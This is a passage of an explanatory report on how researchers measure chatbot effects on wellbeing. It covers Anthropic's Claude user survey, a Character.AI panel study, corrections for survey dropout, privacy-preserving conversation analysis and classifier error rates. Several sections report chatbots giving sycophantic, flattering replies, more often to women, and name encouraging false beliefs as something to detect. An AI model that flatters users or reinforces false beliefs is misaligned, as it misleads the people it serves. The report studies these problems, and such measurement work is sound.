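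Changes within one person are also hard to see because every score contains some noise. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8 (meaning that 80% of the variation between people is real), then noise alone gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of

0.6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.38

One person's score would have to change by about 0.74, or 1.96 times that, before a researcher could be fairly confident that the person had changed. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, so a study can detect a small average shift without identifying which users changed.

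### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, released on 2 December 2026, is the largest published study that links repeated wellbeing surveys to a chatbot's usage logs. It concludes that people's wellbeing was more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives most of the figures.

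Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. They were active, paying users, and Anthropic combined their questionnaires with interviews conducted by an AI and with its usage logs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). The questionnaire covered four aspects of wellbeing:

- life satisfaction
- capability, meaning how able people feel
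- self-knowledge, meaning how well they know their own views and why they hold them
- relationships with other people

In March, 92% of respondents rated their capability positively and 85% their self-knowledge, but only 60% their relationships. About 70% said their life was going well or very well, which is close to the figures for the American and global public in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. But one might have expected Claude users to score higher than the public, because people who pay for an AI subscription probably earn more than average, and richer people tend to report higher satisfaction.

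虎嗅网 reports that minutes on Claude.ai, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had virtually no correlation with any of the four wellbeing scores. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, although the top 1% of the 2,192 people was only about 22. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a weak positive link with life satisfaction and capability, which income might explain.

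With around 2,000 people, a study can estimate a correlation to within about 0.04, so the near-zero results make a strong overall link unlikely. They are still compatible with chatbot use helping some people and harming others in roughly equal numbers, and Anthropic warns that averages may hide such differences. The study also included only Claude users, so its range of use doesn't extend down to zero. The log covers only Claude, so someone who spends three hours a night with a different chatbot could appear as a light user.

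### Deliberate use

Anthropic also asked whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of it, and combined the answers into a score for "intentionality". In March, 86% said their use was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used AI, but 38% sometimes used it out of habit without needing to. People with higher scores tended to do better on all four wellbeing measures:

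| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The right-hand column is the square of the correlation. Even for self-knowledge, 87% of the variation between people is not explained by how deliberately they say they use AI.

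Some of the link could come from people who rate themselves highly on everything. Someone who ticks "agree" without much thought will seem deliberate, capable and content. 虎嗅网 reports that when Anthropic adjusted for this habit, the links with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear, while those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

A standard way to make such an adjustment is the partial correlation. If r is the correlation between two scores, and a and b are their correlations with a general tendency to answer favourably, the adjusted correlation is

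(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a and b are both 0.35, which is an assumption and not a figure from Anthropic. A correlation of 0.36 would then fall to 0.27, and one of 0.17 would fall to 0.05. A modest habit of answering favourably could therefore account for most of a weak correlation while leaving much of a stronger one.

Even after the adjustment, the comparison between how people used AI and how much they used it isn't entirely fair. The amount of use came from logs, but deliberate use came from the same questionnaire as the wellbeing scores. Two answers that a person gives in the same mood on the same afternoon tend to agree better than an answer and a log. The questions also overlap. Anthropic's self-knowledge measure asks whether people rely on their own judgement when they make decisions, and someone who says yes is likely to say that they decide when to use AI.

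Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open the app when they could have asked a friend. In both cases wellbeing would affect how people use AI, so teaching people to use Claude more deliberately might not make them happier. Age is a further complication, because the average intentionality score was 3.54 out of 5 among users aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those over 65, and people of different ages differ in many other ways.

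### The fall in felt capability

Of the four scores, only capability changed significantly by September. Among the 624 people who answered twice, it fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The largest drop, 0.12, was on the statement that they were building new knowledge and skills. The overall score for deliberate use held steady, but people became less likely to say that they controlled how much they used AI or that using it was a considered choice.

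Scores fell furthest among young people, with 虎嗅网 reporting that the capability score fell by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24, three times the average fall. 凤凰网 gives 0.27 as the fall for the single statement about new skills, but it is exactly three times the overall fall of 0.09, so it fits the whole score better. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable for a while.

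More use of Claude doesn't seem to explain the fall, since people whose use increased over the six months felt slightly more capable, 凤凰网 reports. Another explanation may be that the questions asked about progress. One asked whether people could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier, and another whether they were building new skills. Someone who learned a lot in their first year with AI and then levelled off could honestly give a lower answer in September while being just as able as in March. Anthropic similarly suspects that people felt they were improving more slowly.

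People's ratings of their own capability could also stay steady while their skills decline. Anthropic analysed 535 interviews about skills but did not test the skills themselves. In the interviews, 80% of people described gaining or improving a skill, and 15% described a skill getting worse. Among those aged 18 to 24, 25% described such a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. But people who had lost a skill, or handed one over to AI, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have started to count what they can do with AI as their own ability, so a programmer who can no longer write code by hand might still feel capable while they have access to AI. Of the new skills people described, 69% involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the improvements in existing skills.

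Interviews and scores differed in a similar way on relationships. Of 578 people interviewed about them, 48% said AI had changed nothing, but 7% had begun asking AI for help they would once have asked other people for, and 5% described friction or distance. The average relationship score didn't change significantly, but an average can easily stay level when a small group loses something and another small group gains.

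### Flattering replies

Anthropic also checked the same people's conversations for sycophancy. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations contained a clearly sycophantic reply, compared with 2.6% of men's, according to 虎嗅网. The gap was 6.1 percentage points when Anthropic counted by user instead of by conversation. Women talked with Claude more about feelings and creative work, and men more about code and research. Adjusting for the kinds of conversation people had reduced the gap to 2.3 points, so subject matter accounts for more than half of it. The rest has no clear explanation.

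People who felt more capable received fewer sycophantic replies. They also used Claude more for work, handed it whole tasks more often and were less hostile towards it. The study can't establish whether flattery undermines people's confidence or whether there is a simpler explanation: people who feel unsure of themselves bring up more personal problems, and Claude flatters people more when they discuss those.

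By September, the share of conversations with clearly sycophantic replies had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to its own work on the problem. Users' sense of their own capability did not rise over the same months. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of flattery on how capable people feel, because too much else changed between March and September.

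### Stated limits and outside criticism

Anthropic acknowledges that the study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. The study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, cites an Al Jazeera article in which outside experts raised other objections. Anthropic wrote its own questions, and Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". He also doubted that the results apply to people outside the sample. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest in a company studying its own product, but said the results matched his own observation that what people do with AI matters more than how long they use it.

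Allem's objection about scales seems right for life satisfaction and relationships, where good short scales have existed for decades. It also limits how far we can interpret the fall in capability, because there is no outside data on how much such a score normally changes between spring and autumn. The objection matters less for correlations within the sample, because everyone answered the same questions.

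Experts also criticised the loss of participants. Only 28.5% of the March group answered again, and the missing answers from the other 1,568 people could easily reverse the main finding about change. The 624 who returned lost 0.09 points of capability on average. If the missing people gained an average of just 0.036 points, the full group would show no average change.

### A year with Character.AI

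In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, and a similar proportion dropped out. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured wellbeing with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, an established scale that covers several aspects of psychological and social life.

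Zhang and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their chatbot use rather than on logs. They asked how far chatbots had become part of people's daily lives, and how much people confided in them and used them for companionship. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. The results were similar when they left these people out.

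People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who still did had lower wellbeing than their earlier wellbeing would predict. Zhang and colleagues calculated this indirect link between early use and later wellbeing by multiplying the link between early and later use by the link between later use and later wellbeing. The result was −0.03, so people one standard deviation higher in early intensity ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through their later use. The figures for companionship and confiding were −0.02. Apart from these indirect links, early use had no significant link with later wellbeing.

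Zhang and colleagues think that time with chatbots replaces time with people. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing, through in-person contact, of about −0.02. After allowing for in-person contact, the remaining link was no longer statistically significant.

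This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the study measured in-person contact only at the second survey, at the same time as later use and wellbeing. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern with the cause running the other way. Zhang and colleagues also note that two surveys can't show how use and wellbeing affect each other between surveys, and that they don't know how Character.AI changed its models during the study.

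The Character.AI and Claude results may not conflict, even though they look like opposites. In the Character.AI study, the direct and indirect links for intensity add up to about −0.06. Anthropic's study could have missed an effect of that size, because only 624 people answered twice and it can estimate a link between changes in use and changes in wellbeing only to within about 0.08. The users also differ, since people go to Character.AI largely for company and role-play, while many of Anthropic's participants used Claude for work.

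### Who came back, and how Zhang and colleagues corrected for it

Most of the people who dropped out of the Character.AI study could not be reached. Zhang and colleagues had recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 59.5% of the original group were no longer active there. Of the approximately 478 people who could still be reached, 439 answered, or roughly 92%.

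Happier people were more likely to drop out, contrary to what one might expect. The odds of returning were about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing in the first survey, and about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use. The people who stayed were therefore less happy than the original group and used chatbots less intensively. Perhaps people whose lives are going well have less need for the small payments that surveys offer.

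To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a method that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It has two steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of returning from what the first survey recorded, such as wellbeing, chatbot use, age and relationship status. Zhang and colleagues also included how many tasks the person had completed on Prolific.
2. Turn that chance into a number that is larger for people who were unlikely to return, and add it to the model of later wellbeing as another explanatory variable.

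The number is the inverse Mills ratio, φ(z)/Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the person's chance of returning and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance gets 1.40. A person who returned despite a low chance probably had a reason the study didn't record. If wellbeing among such people is unusually high or low, the extra variable accounts for this and keeps it from distorting the other estimates.

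The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on their wellbeing. The number of past Prolific tasks is a good candidate because it predicted returning better than anything else. But someone who has completed thousands of online tasks may also spend a lot of time at home alone, so the number of tasks may not be as separate from wellbeing as the method requires. The method also assumes that unrecorded influences follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues accept that it can't remove all the bias.

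*The Rise of AI Companions* used the same kind of correction for missing chat histories. Only 237 of its 1,131 participants shared theirs, and their chats may well differ from those of people unwilling to share.

### How much the missing answers could hide

Before correcting anything, a company can work out how far wrong the answers could possibly be. Suppose that 28.5% of users reply to a follow-up survey, as in Anthropic's study, and 80% of them give a positive answer. The users who replied and were positive make up

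0.285 × 0.80 = 22.8%

of everyone invited. If every missing user would have given a negative answer, the true share is 22.8%. If every one of them would have been positive, it is 22.8% + 71.5% = 94.3%. Without further assumptions, the data say only that the share lies somewhere between the two. The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers should report such bounds before they add assumptions to narrow them.

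The width of the range is the proportion who didn't reply, here 71.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 624 answers is about three points either way, but it accounts only for chance differences in who was sampled. A company that reports "80%, plus or minus 3" leaves out the much larger uncertainty from people who didn't reply.

If the company invited ten times as many people and 28.5% replied again, the margin of error would shrink to one point, but the bounds would stay the same. A higher response rate would narrow them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 participants completed the three-week study, so the same calculation would give a range only about 15 points wide. The study's main analysis used only the people who finished, which is much easier to defend with 15% missing than with 71.5%.

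The extremes are unlikely, and a company can replace them with assumptions it states openly. If between 60% and 85% of the missing users would have been positive, the overall share is between 65.7% and 83.6%. The company can also calculate how unhappy the missing users would have to be to change the result. Fewer than half of all users would be positive only if the share among the missing were below 38%. Readers can then judge whether the missing users could be that much less happy than the ones who replied.

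When a company runs a second survey, it has the first answers of everyone who dropped out, so it can check whether they were already lonelier or less satisfied than those who stayed. It can't do this for people who declined the first survey, because they left no answers to compare. Anthropic's 2,192 participants, for example, had all agreed to take part in March.

### Reweighting with usage logs

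A company that runs a chatbot has usage logs for every user who didn't reply. If people who had stopped using the chatbot rarely answer, the company can give more weight to the few who do. The invented example below uses the same response rate and the same 80% as before.

| Use in the past month | Invited | Replied | Positive among those who replied | Weight of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most days | 600 | 290 | 90% | 2.1 |
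| Some days | 800 | 220 | 75% | 3.6 |
| None | 600 | 60 | 50% | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 570 | 80% | |

The weight is the number invited divided by the number who replied, so each reply from someone who had stopped stands for ten people. The reweighted share is

(600 × 90% + 800 × 75% + 600 × 50%) / 2,000 = 72%

The raw figure was eight points too high because frequent users were happier and more likely to answer. Correcting for this makes the estimate less precise. Sixty people now account for 30% of the result, and the 570 replies are about as informative as 394 equally weighted ones.

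The calculation assumes that, within each row, the people who replied are like those who didn't. Usage logs can't confirm this. Suppose Ruth stopped using the chatbot in June. Her father may have recovered, so she had no more forms to fill in. Or she may have sent her brother a message that the chatbot drafted, lost touch with him, and never wanted to think about it again. The log would show a last visit in June either way. If people in the first situation answer the survey and people in the second delete the invitation, reweighting counts each reply ten times but still leaves out the people in the second situation.

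In the example, suppose only 20% of the 540 former users who didn't reply would have been positive, instead of 50%. The positive share among all 600 former users would then be 23%, and the overall figure would be about 64%. Dividing users into finer groups by time of day, session length or years of membership wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the log doesn't record why they left. The Heckman correction tries to allow for such hidden reasons, but it relies on assumptions about them that the data can't fully test.

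The more reliable remedy is to follow up with some of the people who didn't respond. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending a cheap questionnaire to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of those who didn't return it. A chatbot company could pick 100 of its 1,430 non-respondents at random, pay them properly and contact them by phone as well as email. Suppose that 80 of them answer and 48 are positive. The share among non-respondents is then between 48% and 68%, depending on how the other 20 would have answered, and the overall share is between 57% and 71%. With only 100 people in the sample, each end of the overall range is uncertain by about seven points, but the range is now 14.3 points wide instead of 71.5.

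## Linking answers to conversations without exposing them

Researchers can use usage logs to correct for people who don't reply to a survey. They can also link the logs to survey answers to study which kinds of use go with loneliness or regret. People are poor at estimating how much they use a chatbot and what for, so asking them would be simpler but less reliable.

### Why people's own estimates aren't enough

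*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies…* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both logs and people's own estimates of their use, mostly of phones and social media. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, the correlation between the two was 0.38, so estimates and logs shared about 14% of their variation. The average estimate came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. The other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't fix the problem by adjusting everyone's answer in the same direction.

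Random errors in people's estimates of their chatbot use tend to hide real links. Suppose chatbot use has a true correlation of 0.20 with loneliness. If people's estimates correlate at 0.38 with their actual use, a survey would show a correlation of about 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.08, which a study of 400 people would probably miss.

Errors in self-reported use can create false associations if they aren't random. Parry and colleagues point to a study in which the size of people's errors depended on their wellbeing. If a lonely person and someone who isn't lonely each spend ten hours a month with a chatbot, but the lonely person worries about it and reports fifteen, loneliness will appear linked to heavier use in a survey. The Character.AI study in the previous section used self-reports and Anthropic's study used logs, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

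Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. Someone can use a chatbot for three hours a day without any problem, so the weak correlation isn't necessarily a fault, but it does mean that researchers can't substitute one measure for the other.

### Consent and who holds the key

To link answers to logs without using names, researchers can give each participant a random code. The list that matches codes to accounts is called the key. A careful study could work like this:

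1. The company asks users for two separate permissions, one to use their survey answers and one to link those answers to their conversations.
2. It gives everyone who agrees a random code and keeps the key. An outside team, for example at a university, collects the survey answers under the codes and never learns the names.
3. The company's software works out a few facts about each account, such as the number of active days and the share of conversations about family conflict. It sends these to the outside team under the same codes.
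4. The outside team joins the two files.
5. Until a date that participants know in advance, anyone can withdraw and have their data deleted. The company then destroys the key.

It is important to keep the key and the answers apart, because if the company holds both, an employee could look up what Ruth said about being lonely. Even without the key, the company might recognise her in the joined file if she was the only user who was active on 26 days and sent exactly 412 messages. Reporting ranges instead of exact figures makes this harder. Coded data is still not anonymous, and EU data protection law treats it as personal data for whoever holds the key.

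Asking for permission also changes who is in the study. Ruth may be willing to tell a survey that she is lonely but not to link that answer to her conversations about her brother. Most participants in *The Rise of AI Companions* likewise kept their chat histories private. The company should at least compare the survey answers of people who allowed linking with those of people who refused. Ruth also can't consent for her father and brother, who appear throughout her conversations, which is a good reason not to let people read the conversations even when the user has agreed.

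### How Anthropic's tool works

Anthropic built a tool for studying conversations that no researcher reads. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. **A model answers a question about each conversation.** A researcher might ask, "What does the user want help with?" The model has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For one of Ruth's conversations it might write, "The user asked for help replying to a sibling about a parent's care."
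2. **Software groups similar answers.** It turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups.
3. **The tool drops small groups.** Each group needs a minimum number of conversations and also of accounts. Without the second rule, one person with sixty conversations about the same quarrel could form a group alone.
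4. **A stronger model describes each group.** It reads a sample of the answers, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. Ruth's conversation might end up under "Get advice on family disagreements about caring for elderly parents".
5. **Another model checks the descriptions.** It rates each one for privacy and removes those that reveal too much.

Researchers see the descriptions and the share of conversations in each group. If the question is multiple-choice, the tool skips the grouping and counts the answers. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

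To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A 3, the lowest acceptable rating, means the text might narrow the person down to one of a few thousand. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the answers from step 1. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4.

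These results depend on the accuracy of the model that did the rating. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. The test was deliberately hard, but the 2% error rate is still larger than the 1.5% the model found after step 1, so the 1.5% is a rough estimate.

The tool also assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right one of 20 topic categories. When people checked 200 real conversations, they judged 96% of the model's summaries to be accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

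When Anthropic's staff use the tool to investigate misuse, they skip two of these protections, the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends on the company's internal rules as well as the tool's design.

The grouped results also don't show which conversations belong to which survey answers. To learn whether lonely users discuss different things, a company could run the tool separately on conversations from people who said they were lonely and from people who didn't. But splitting the sample makes every group smaller, so more groups fall below the minimum.

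### OpenAI's survey and classifiers

In a study with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI kept the link between conversations and people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, wrote 25 classifiers for signs of emotional use. Five were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 looked for narrower signs, such as the assistant calling the user "honey", and ran only if a related broad classifier had found something. The system made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. It stored only the labels, under an internal user identifier, and nobody read the conversations.

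The study compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to it aloud. One group was heavy users, who had each been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The other was a random sample of voice users. In November 2024, a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions about how they saw ChatGPT. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were heavy users.

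The analysis linking survey answers to conversation labels covered about 400 people, fewer than one in ten of those who replied. It included heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT or sought support in more of their conversations.

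The match suggests that the classifiers detect something real and that people's answers reflect how they talk to ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether seeing ChatGPT as a friend is good for them, because the pop-up covered only ChatGPT and not their lives. OpenAI and MIT studied that question in the four-week trial mentioned earlier, with participants' explicit consent to individual analysis.

Phang and colleagues also found that emotional use was very unevenly spread. Of about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. The top tenth did so regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The logs can't show whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

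The survey probably missed some of the most relevant people because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Users could also ignore the pop-up, so those who answered may differ from those who didn't.

### What differential privacy adds

Even correct totals can reveal something about one person. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example in which the tool reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium. The tool hides the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Comparing two totals can also reveal information about one person. If a report counts 212 conversations about a subject and the same report without Ruth's conversation counts 211, hers was about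 that subject.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to the results. An analysis M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x could be the dataset with one of Ruth's conversations and x′ the same dataset without it. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including the conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely, since e^0.04 ≈ 1.04. If ε is 5 instead, including it can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

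A simple way to protect a count is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average. An error that size makes no practical difference to a category of 50,000 conversations but can badly distort a category of 40.

Grouping alone protects people only if an outsider lacks the remaining information needed to identify them. The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if an outsider knows every other conversation in the dataset. Privacy budgets also add up, so a company that publishes several reports on the same data can track the total risk. Outsiders can still draw conclusions about Ruth from general findings. If a study shows that people who use chatbots late at night tend to be lonely, a neighbour who sees her light on may guess that she is lonely, whether or not she took part in the study.

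*SHIP* (2026), a comparison of five methods with formal guarantees, describes Google's tool Urania as a differentially private version of Anthropic's Clio. According to *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the tool adds noise when it forms groups and again when it counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out private details, but Urania's guarantee holds even if a model ignores such instructions.

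The protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on public conversations, and measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found. Each total privacy budget below is the sum of the budgets for forming groups, counting their members, counting keywords and building the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
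|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

With the high setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. A privacy budget of 17 guarantees very little, because e^17 is about 24 million. The remaining descriptions were readable. When a model compared them with the non-private ones, it preferred the private version 62% to 70% of the time, though it gave both very low marks when it scored them separately.

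Large samples make much smaller privacy budgets workable. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. The researchers described about 800 groups without looking at any image or prompt, and kept the total privacy budget for their statistics to 0.04 or less.

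These guarantees apply to each conversation separately, not to all of a person's conversations together. If Ruth had 26 conversations in the sample, their combined budget would be 26 × 0.04 = 1.04, and her presence could make a result up to 2.8 times as likely. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. This matters for wellbeing research because the heaviest users have the most conversations and therefore the weakest protection.

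Noise and minimum group sizes also remove small groups first, and OpenAI's study found emotional use concentrated among a few people, so a grouped report could describe ordinary users well and leave out everyone in Ruth's position. For rare problems, asking a fixed yes-or-no question about every conversation works better. If 1,000 conversations out of a million have the problem, noise of about 10 changes the count by only about 1%.

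### Three outside teams and the errors they couldn't check

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies of Claude conversations, which it believes was a first for an AI company. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford studied how people work with Claude, and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time programmers save. Each team had results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

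The contracts let Anthropic review the work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information, and accuracy. The teams could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Still, the company had existing relationships with all three teams, ran the tool for them, and checked every group description before they saw it. It removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions because they explained how users got around its safeguards, and it told the teams why. It also withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions, for a different reason described below.

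Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, though distinctive wording let them link one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had tested a local copy of the tool on invented medical conversations and found that private details can get through its layered protections, though rarely in large samples. They argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule this out, because the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

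The teams' early findings depend heavily on a model's judgement. The Stanford team reported that people handed Claude work with serious consequences in more than half of conversations, but a model decided what counted as serious. The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But the model judged both Claude's behaviour and the user's mood from the same conversation, so a friendly tone could have raised both ratings. Asking users about their mood in a separate survey would give better evidence.

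The results also depended on how the teams worded their questions. Anthropic's staff usually revise a question over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude conversations, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading, though nobody could confirm this by reading the conversations.

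Anthropic describes two ways such errors arise. A model that has to give an answer will give one even if the conversation offers no evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might classify someone who wants book recommendations as preferring to sit still. Every question therefore needs an option such as "nothing notable". The model also tends to describe minor problems in strong terms, partly because its instructions encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly. It can label simple agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", for example.

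The published accuracy figures measure how well the tool identified topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Those questions matter most in a study of whether a chatbot is good for people. Anthropic also advises against using a group's size to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Fixed categories are more suitable for that, as long as the classifier's errors are known.

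### When most flags are wrong

Even a classifier that is right about 99% of the time can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose it looks for conversations in which a chatbot encourages a false belief, and that these make up 1 in 1,000, close to the 1 in 1,300 that Sharma and colleagues rated as having severe potential to distort beliefs. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone, is 99%. In a million conversations, it would give these results:

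| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. A company that reported the share of flagged conversations would give a figure of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

If the company knows how often the classifier makes each kind of error, it can work backwards to the true rate:

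true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, the correct rate of 1 in 1,000. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result a lot. The table shows the results if the company assumes 99% and is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Actual specificity | Share flagged | Estimated rate, assuming 99% |
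|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.19% | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| 99.0% | 1.09% | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 99.1% | 0.99% | −0.1 in 1,000 |

The estimate is twice the true rate in the first row and an impossible negative number in the last. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need people to check about 38,000 conversations without the problem.

Published checks are much smaller. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that, for a study of emotional conversations with Claude, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share data. Claude's labels matched theirs between 84.3% and 93.9% of the time, depending on the question. This is reasonable for describing common kinds of conversation, but an agreement rate combines missed cases with false alarms, so it can't be used to work out the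 specificity that the formula needs. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms in 100 conversations, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which is thirty times the rate of the problem in the example.

Checking the flagged conversations directly is more practical. If people read 500 of them, with the users' permission, and find that about 8% are real cases, the company can estimate that between 640 and 1,160 of its 10,890 flags are correct. This estimate doesn't count the cases the classifier missed, and users who give permission may differ from those who don't.

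The company could also run a second classifier on everything the first one flags. If the second is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 89% of the conversations that both flag are real cases. But similar models are likely to misclassify the same conversations. If the second classifier also flags half of the first one's false alarms, only 14% are real cases.

Classifier errors also distort comparisons between survey groups. Suppose that the problem affects 2 in 1,000 conversations among lonely users and 1 in 1,000 among everyone else. The original classifier would flag 1.18% of lonely users' conversations and 1.09% of everyone else's. The problem would be twice as common among lonely users, but the classifier would flag their conversations only 8% more often.

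False alarms can also create a difference where there is none. Lonely users may talk more about their feelings, which could confuse the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of their ordinary conversations and 1% of other people's, lonely users would have 46% more flags even if the problem were equally common in both groups. Long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. Phang and colleagues warn that false positives become more likely if a single message is enough to flag a whole conversation. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of a false flag is 1% for a conversation of 10 messages and almost 10% for one of 100. Before a company links flags to loneliness, it has to check the classifier separately on lonely and other users, and on conversations of similar length.

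## Using comparison groups to separate the assistant's effect from the user's circumstances

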